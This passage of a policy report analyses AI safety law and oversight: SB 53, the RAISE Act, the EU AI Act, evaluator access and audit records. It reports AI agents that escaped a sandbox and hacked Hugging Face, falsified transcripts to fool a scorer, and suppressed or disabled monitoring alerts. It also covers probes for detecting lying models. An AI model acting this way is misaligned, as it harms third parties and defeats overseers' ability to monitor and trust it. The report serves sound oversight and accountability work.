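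SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

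A false statement does not break this rule if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If a regulator challenged Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating, for instance, this exception would apply only if Anthropic had given the rating in good faith and had been reasonable in not checking the contractor platforms where its bioweapon filters were off.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach \$1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the \$500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law but could not be fined under it.

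### Reports by employees

The law's whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the developer has violated SB 53, the developer must not punish them for telling certain people. The law also bans contracts and company policies that forbid such reports. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

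Embedded assessors are not on the list of people who can receive a protected report. An engineer who knew that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for two weeks would therefore be safer telling the attorney general than telling Apollo, if the gap in monitoring was serious enough to qualify for protection.

Whether SB 53 protects an employee's disclosure depends partly on who receives it, as Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI shows. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for communicating with METR, and SB 53 does not specifically protect those communications. He believes he was really fired for his warnings about monitoring, which the law could protect if he gave them to managers and they concerned a catastrophic risk.

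An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This gives companies a good reason to record why they dismiss people at the time, since an explanation written after a lawsuit begins will be much less persuasive.

Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously within the company. For these internal reports, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold the report from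 that person but doesn't have to.

This could have helped OpenAI's earlier directors, who learned of the ChatGPT release in India only through a chance hallway encounter. But the channel covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, and the dispute over GPT-4's safety approvals might not have qualified. A quarter is also a long time to wait if the company is about to release a dangerous model.

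The law requires companies to share the actual reports and responses, so a short summary from a lawyer should not be enough. But it does not explicitly require companies to share them in writing, or set how long they must keep the reports. The \$1 million penalty does not cover this duty, because the duty is in a separate part of the law that employees enforce through their own lawsuits.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

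Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating it. The group had compared two public documents, OpenAI's safety framework and the system card for its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from doing things like deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing the model.

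OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The system card also puts the model below the "high" level for AI self-improvement, a separate category.

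The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that helped draft SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

Neither critic was neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups in 2025 during its legal fight with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. But the complaint relied on public documents, so the critics' motives matter little.

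OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable misstatements but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its own framework. The case would therefore depend largely on what the framework meant. Pre-release minutes showing that OpenAI's safety advisers already read the rule this way would support the company. If the reading first appeared in a draft of the system card, it would look more like a change to the rule, and a change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days.

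The Midas Project had no right to see such minutes or to sue for penalties. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The complaint still shows that SB 53 has some value, since outsiders found a possible violation within days and without any special access. Before 2026, the same mismatch would usually have been only a broken promise. But a company can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

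### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested a different part of the law, the duty to report critical safety incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, write that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. They describe the definition as narrow, limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

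1. unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The attack clearly did not fit any of the first three, because there is no sign that it injured anyone or came close to causing \$1 billion in damage. Whether it fit the fourth is much less clear, because the fourth does not require actual harm.

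KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both this account and the description by Goyal and colleagues make the exclusion broader than it is in the law's text. The fourth category excludes deception of the developer only when it occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion probably does not apply to any deception of OpenAI during the test.

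There is also evidence of deception. Agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's "controls or monitoring". It could also point out that the falsifications investigators found were small tests.

The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can work around technical controls. This statement supports the case for reporting, but it does not show that an incident with dozens of deaths or \$1 billion in damage had become materially more likely. Goyal and colleagues may still be right that OpenAI had no duty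 to report, but the text does not settle the question.

If the duty did apply, the deadline is also unclear. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, so a 15-day deadline counted from then would have been August 4. But the outside researchers did not learn until their third visit, after August 12, that agents had falsified transcripts. If the deception was what made this a critical safety incident, OpenAI could argue that the 15 days began when it discovered the deception.

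The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. SB 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's public account was far more detailed than the law requires.

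The gap in the law matters most for incidents that no victim has noticed. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret for long. If an escaped agent attacks a company that never notices, outsiders may hear about it only if the developer chooses to tell them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. He said he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that there was more to do.

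### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has investigative powers that don't come from SB 53. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of the month he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company in San Francisco.

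The suit, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, makes two claims under laws much older than frontier AI. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

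The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay \$2,500 per violation for each defendant. It is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

The state says it had few internal records to work with. According to its complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but may not know firsthand.

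The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defined losing control, which could mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face.

The complaint also draws on OpenAI's publications, and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes two of them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Using these reports against OpenAI is legitimate, but other companies may conclude that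 publishing less is safer.

OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint about being singled out is fair with regard to misbehaving agents, which other developers have also disclosed. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, because that claim depends on what OpenAI itself said and did.

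OpenAI also denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It could have given those briefings and still handed over few of the documents the state wanted. The 2025 restructuring agreement already gave Bonta the right to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff, so his decision to subpoena the company and then sue suggests that conversations had not been enough.

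Internal records could also resolve a disagreement about when OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on July 19. The California Attorney General's Office states in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. Both accounts could be true, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16. Alert logs and messages between the two companies would show what prompted OpenAI to look.

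The state may get those records if the case continues. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper on audits, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may not see much of it if the two sides settle first. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, which is useful because SB 53's retention rule covers only redacted publications. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

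Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The order would make outside oversight a condition of doing that work, which no American state has done by statute.

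### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had stronger record-keeping requirements than SB 53. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. State officials could also have asked to see a company's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

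Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text modelled on California's. The final act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, to assess developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require an outside audit.

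Opponents of the bill, including a political group backed by both the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down. That objection is weaker now that the two states' laws are so similar. But the compromise also weakened the requirement for detailed test records, which would have been the most useful one to outside parties. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, those records would have let an evaluator repeat the tests that OpenAI used to conclude that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

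### The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan

A federal law could replace both state laws or add to them. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill in the House of Representatives that will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. An audit requirement would go further than either state's law, but its value would depend on who chose the auditors and which records they could demand.

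Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

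Dario Amodei proposed much stronger legislation in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal comes from a company executive and is not a bill. Amodei opposes a general pause.

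Under this plan, evaluators would no longer depend on an invitation, which would remove the main weakness of METR's pilot and of the contracts at OpenAI. The waiting period would be harder to enforce. An inspector would have to know when the new model became available, whether it was "much stronger" than the last one, and whether anybody had used it for research during the wait. Checking for such use would take complete access logs, preferably from a system the research team did not control. None of this would work for a model the government didn't know existed, so the law would probably also need a reliable way to detect large training runs.

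David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company would use regulation to protect itself from competition. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules, and a government that can block training could favour some companies over others. But the cost of checking is unlikely to shut out serious competitors. AVERI estimates that a basic audit would cost at most 0.12% of the yearly revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large. The waiting period would also slow the leading company most, and that might well be Anthropic.

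Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had objected to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk supported. He argued that if experiments are unsafe "we have to shut the labs down", and that developers already face enormous liability for damage their models do. Nvidia sells chips to these developers, so it would lose business if they slowed down. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only if victims or prosecutors can find out what happened. California has been trying to find out since September, and it says it still doesn't know how many incidents there have been.

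## The European Union's AI Act and how much access an evaluator needs

California's attorney general subpoenaed and then sued OpenAI, but the state says it still received few internal records. The European Union's AI Act gives broader rights to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can demand documents about a model and test the model itself without waiting for an incident. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that refuse.

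These powers cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

### What developers must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the main documentation duties. Annex XI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists what the technical documentation must contain at a minimum, including the reasons for key design choices, the source of the training data and the amount of computing used. Developers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation methods and any adversarial testing in detail.

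| Information | Who must provide it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on the model's design, training and test results | All developers, except those of some open-source models | The AI Office and national regulators, on request |
| A guide to the model's abilities and limits | All developers, with the same exception | Companies that build products on the model |
| A summary of the training content | All developers | The public |
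| A safety report on each model with systemic risk | Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice | The AI Office, by the time of release |

The open-source exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so a developer can't omit information from the technical documentation just because it would be useful to a competitor.

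Article 53 does not set a retention period, but another article requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Developers can also sign the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments, to help show they comply with the Act. Those who sign agree to keep earlier versions of the documentation for the same period. Ten years is twice as long as California requires for unredacted safety documents, but as in California, the requirement covers only the documents and not the raw logs behind them.

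Developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. The AI Office should therefore hear about such a model before its release. It is less clear whether this duty covers a model the developer does not plan to release, like Anthropic's "Model 2", because the Act generally applies only to models a company puts on the EU market.

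### The power to demand documents and test a model

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. This other information could include logs and messages, if they still exist. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

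The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if those answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send queries to the model, or through other means, including source code.

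The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. Access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is roughly what Altman promised evaluators in September. Under the regulation, though, a developer must give the Commission this access by a deadline and must not impose technical limits that hinder the evaluation.

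The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the evaluators who know the developers best may be among the hardest to appoint. Developers can object to an expert but can't veto one. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish their findings.

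Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for negligently or intentionally breaking the rules, ignoring a request, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

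The Commission normally has five years after a breach to impose a fine. Formal steps such as a new request for information restart the five-year period, usually up to a limit of ten years in total. The technical documentation should still exist by then, but the logs may not.

These powers give strong access to documents and models but weaker access to what people said. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing staff or inspecting offices, both of which the Commission can do when it investigates large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. Before it requests access, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing and safeguards, but Article 92 does not require anyone to keep a record of it.

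### The first requests

The Commission first used its power to request information within weeks of gaining it. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

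The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request. But Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply the information, so a developer that ignored a request because of its title would be taking a risk.

On September 11, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about OpenAI's runaway agents. Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That suggests it was not yet ready to run the most demanding evaluations that the July regulation allows.

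Understaffing may also limit the AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

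The AI Office has also opened a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can report problems anonymously, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. California's special whistleblower protections, by contrast, cover only certain safety staff. The AI Office also has a public complaint form, but it excludes breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. A watchdog like the Midas Project could use neither the form nor that channel to report such a breach and would have to write to the AI Office informally.

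### Safety reports and "appropriate" access

Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, though Meta refused when the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

The safety report that signatories send to the AI Office explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable, how it tested the model and what safeguards it uses. The AI Office gets the unredacted report, while the public may get only a summary. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to reliably find rare problems. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random samples would contain no cheating 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

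Signatories to the Code are also expected to have outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what they should receive in each case. It lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

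### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the Code's wording more concrete. The access levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas AVERI's assurance levels grade how much confidence an audit can support.

At the lowest level, the evaluator has "black-box" access and sees only the model's output. "Grey-box" access adds some information from inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. "White-box" access adds the rest, including activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Each level in the table includes everything in the one before.

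| Level | Model access | Technical information | Time | A test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Several versions, including one that does not refuse harmful requests; chains of thought; the option to switch off safety filters | The system prompt; topics excluded from training; how well the safeguards work; statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | Ask the version that does not refuse for help with a weapon, to see whether the model lacks the knowledge or just declines to share it |
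| 2, grey-box | Log-probabilities; fine-tuning (extra training) on the evaluator's own data | How the company ran its own tests; how it connects the model to tools | At least 20 business days | Fine-tune the model to see whether a little training brings out a hidden dangerous ability |
| 3, white-box | All activations; training with objectives that the evaluator designs; direct access to the safety filters | A detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Search the activations for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test |

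Log-probabilities are especially useful for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has a chance of only

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

of seeing it even once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could supply the text of the answer and multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. But this works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check.

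Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the Code's three standards, with level 1 as the minimum, though they accept that others may disagree with this reading. They think frontier developers could clearly provide level 2 access. Access has often been worse than level 1. For example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some later agreements, such as Apollo's and Transluce's with OpenAI, allow much more time.

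A single access level can describe a real arrangement poorly. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, had internal transcripts, which belong to level 3, but could not query the main model involved, so their model access was below level 1. Charnock and colleagues allow for such mixed arrangements, and reports would be clearer if evaluators described model access, information and time separately.

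### An experiment on access, queries and computing

Charnock and colleagues argue that different kinds of access usually can't replace one another. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access to a model's internals can make up for it with more queries or computing power.

For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They then varied three things:

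- **access**, which began with only the model's answer, then added its numerical scores or probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one closest to the output
- **queries**, the number of responses from the model that the probe could learn from or examine
- **computing power**, which they measured by the number of parameters in the probe

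They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. For the manipulation and lie tasks, they measured each probe by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
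| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | More queries reduced the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes; a larger probe reduced it by 0.02–0.10; more access reduced it by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | More access raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24–72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 | The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

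A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor can calculate the gap from the model's outputs alone, so they mainly need enough outputs to estimate both averages well and gain little from looking inside the model.

Manipulated answers are a very different case, in which the developer passes off the model's response to a similar input as its response to the auditor's input. A bank might do this by showing an auditor the approval of one applicant as though it were the decision on another. A bare "approve" looks the same whichever applicant produced it, so probes that saw only the model's answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. The hidden layers reveal the swap because they carry traces of the input the model actually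 processed. But the experiment assumes that the developer hands over the true hidden layers for the substituted input. A developer could try to fake those too. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder, but they did not test it.

In the lie-detection task, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had those instructions and judged the same statement correctly without them. More transcripts almost made up for less access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, it was 0.98.

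With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, a model under pressure from a harmful request gave a different answer than it normally would. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 for the Llama model and 0.47 for Mistral, about the same as guessing. In this setting, scores peaked when probes used log-probabilities and fell modestly when they also used hidden layers. Training on more transcripts tended to make probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

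The researchers think the probes may have learned signs specific to one kind of lie, including signs that someone had told the model to deceive. This seriously limits their use in real audits, because an auditor who suspects a new model of deception will rarely have thousands of labelled examples of the relevant kind of lie. A probe's high score on a familiar test could also give the auditor false confidence.

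The results are probably better evidence of which resources matter for each task than of the exact size of the benefit. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with synthetic data. The charts comparing resources show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes performance look somewhat better than an auditor should expect from a single run.

"Computing power" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers found that larger probes did little to improve lie detection, but that result does not show how useful computing was to METR and Redwood Research when they used it to read transcripts at OpenAI.

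The experiment also leaves out documents, logs and interviews. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents and logs to their method later but do not mention interviews. Any of these would be hard to add in the same way, because a log can be decisive for one claim and useless for another. An evaluator checking a claim about a company's conduct, such as whether it kept a monitor running, could learn more from good logs alone than from full access to the weights without logs.

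### Security objections to deeper access

Deeper access creates security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone with access to a model's log-probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture, and that white-box access could help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A malicious evaluator given a version that does not refuse harmful requests could use it to plan a cyberattack.

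Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run only approved operations through an API. They can also use temporary accounts, show each evaluator only what the work requires, and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on site. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such measures can probably manage the risks, as they do in other industries. That seems reasonable for careless leaks, but there is less evidence that the measures would stop a determined spy. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

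The added risk depends heavily on where the evaluation happens. A few vetted evaluators who use a company's own equipment add little to the risk already posed by employees with the same access. A copy of the weights in a regulator's test environment would give hackers another target, and the regulator would need security as good as the developer's.

The objection is also much stronger for weights than for records. Test results, sign-offs and transcripts can reveal trade secrets and dangerous details, but a thief can't run them as a model. A company may therefore have a good reason to withhold its weights, but that reason doesn't justify withholding the log of when staff began using a new model.

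Evaluators can sometimes ask for less than full access. In the lie-detection experiment, the probe used only a summary of 256 numbers for each hidden layer, averaged over the reply. A developer could provide something similar without handing over its weights. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer's calculation or compute the summary with its own code on the developer's servers.

The July regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could see the test questions and might train its model on them, as people feared with FrontierMath. But switching off logging creates a security problem, because if a secret later leaked, the developer would have no record to show whether the evaluators had taken it. One solution would be an encrypted log that the developer stores but cannot read unless an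 independent party, such as a court, releases the key after a suspected breach. The regulation leaves room for this, because it allows the Commission to have logging switched off only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation.

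## How financial auditing, securities supervision and research oversight treat unwritten evidence

The European Commission can demand an AI developer's records, but a power to demand documents doesn't help if nobody wrote anything down. Accountants, stockbrokers and scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. Their rules differ mainly in who has to prove what when a record is missing.

### Audit working papers

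The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215*, adopted in 2004, requires auditors to document the procedures they perform, the evidence they obtain and the conclusions they reach. The file must show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit should be able to follow it.

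Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions. Suppose a team member thinks the client has overvalued its unsold goods, and the partner in charge disagrees. If the issue is significant, the file must include the disagreement and the basis for resolving it.

After releasing the report, the auditor has 14 days to assemble the final file and must then keep it for seven years. Nobody may delete anything from it during that time. Anyone who adds something must record the date, their name and the reason, so that a later explanation can't be mistaken for part of the original file.

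If the file contains no sign of a procedure, the auditor must use "persuasive other evidence" to show that they did the work. An oral explanation alone doesn't count, though it can clarify written evidence. For example, if the file has no record of a required count of warehouse goods, the partner's clear memory of the visit would not be enough. A dated count sheet in an old email might be, and the partner could then explain its abbreviations.

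The PCAOB first proposed a tougher rule, borrowed from California law, under which undocumented work was presumed not to have been done. Some commenters feared that courts would treat this as a rule of evidence. Others said that auditors could never rebut the presumption if oral explanations didn't count. According to its account of the decision, the PCAOB dropped the presumption but left the burden of proof on the auditor. It considered oral explanations slow and sometimes inaccurate, and noted that the staff who know about a job may have moved on. It required auditors to record questions to managers that are important to a particular procedure, but not every conversation.

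Goldman, Landes and Mayes found a common misconception among auditors and the peers who review their work that an oral explanation can replace documentation. They were writing about a similar standard for other audits.

The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's conduct was a legal investigation, so AS 1215 did not apply to it, but the standard helps identify what was wrong with the oral briefing. Auditors sometimes report orally too, for example after reviewing a company's quarterly figures, but they still need a written file to support what they say.

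Under the auditors' rule, WilmerHale would have had to write down why it concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", along with any significant evidence against that conclusion. It would have had to keep the file until at least March 2031. If a director who joined later asked whether the firm had examined the GPT-4 safety approvals, the firm would have to show from the file that it had, because the recollection of someone who attended the briefing would not be enough. The public would probably still not have seen the file, because audit working papers are normally confidential.

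### Brokers' messages and the \$3.5 billion in penalties

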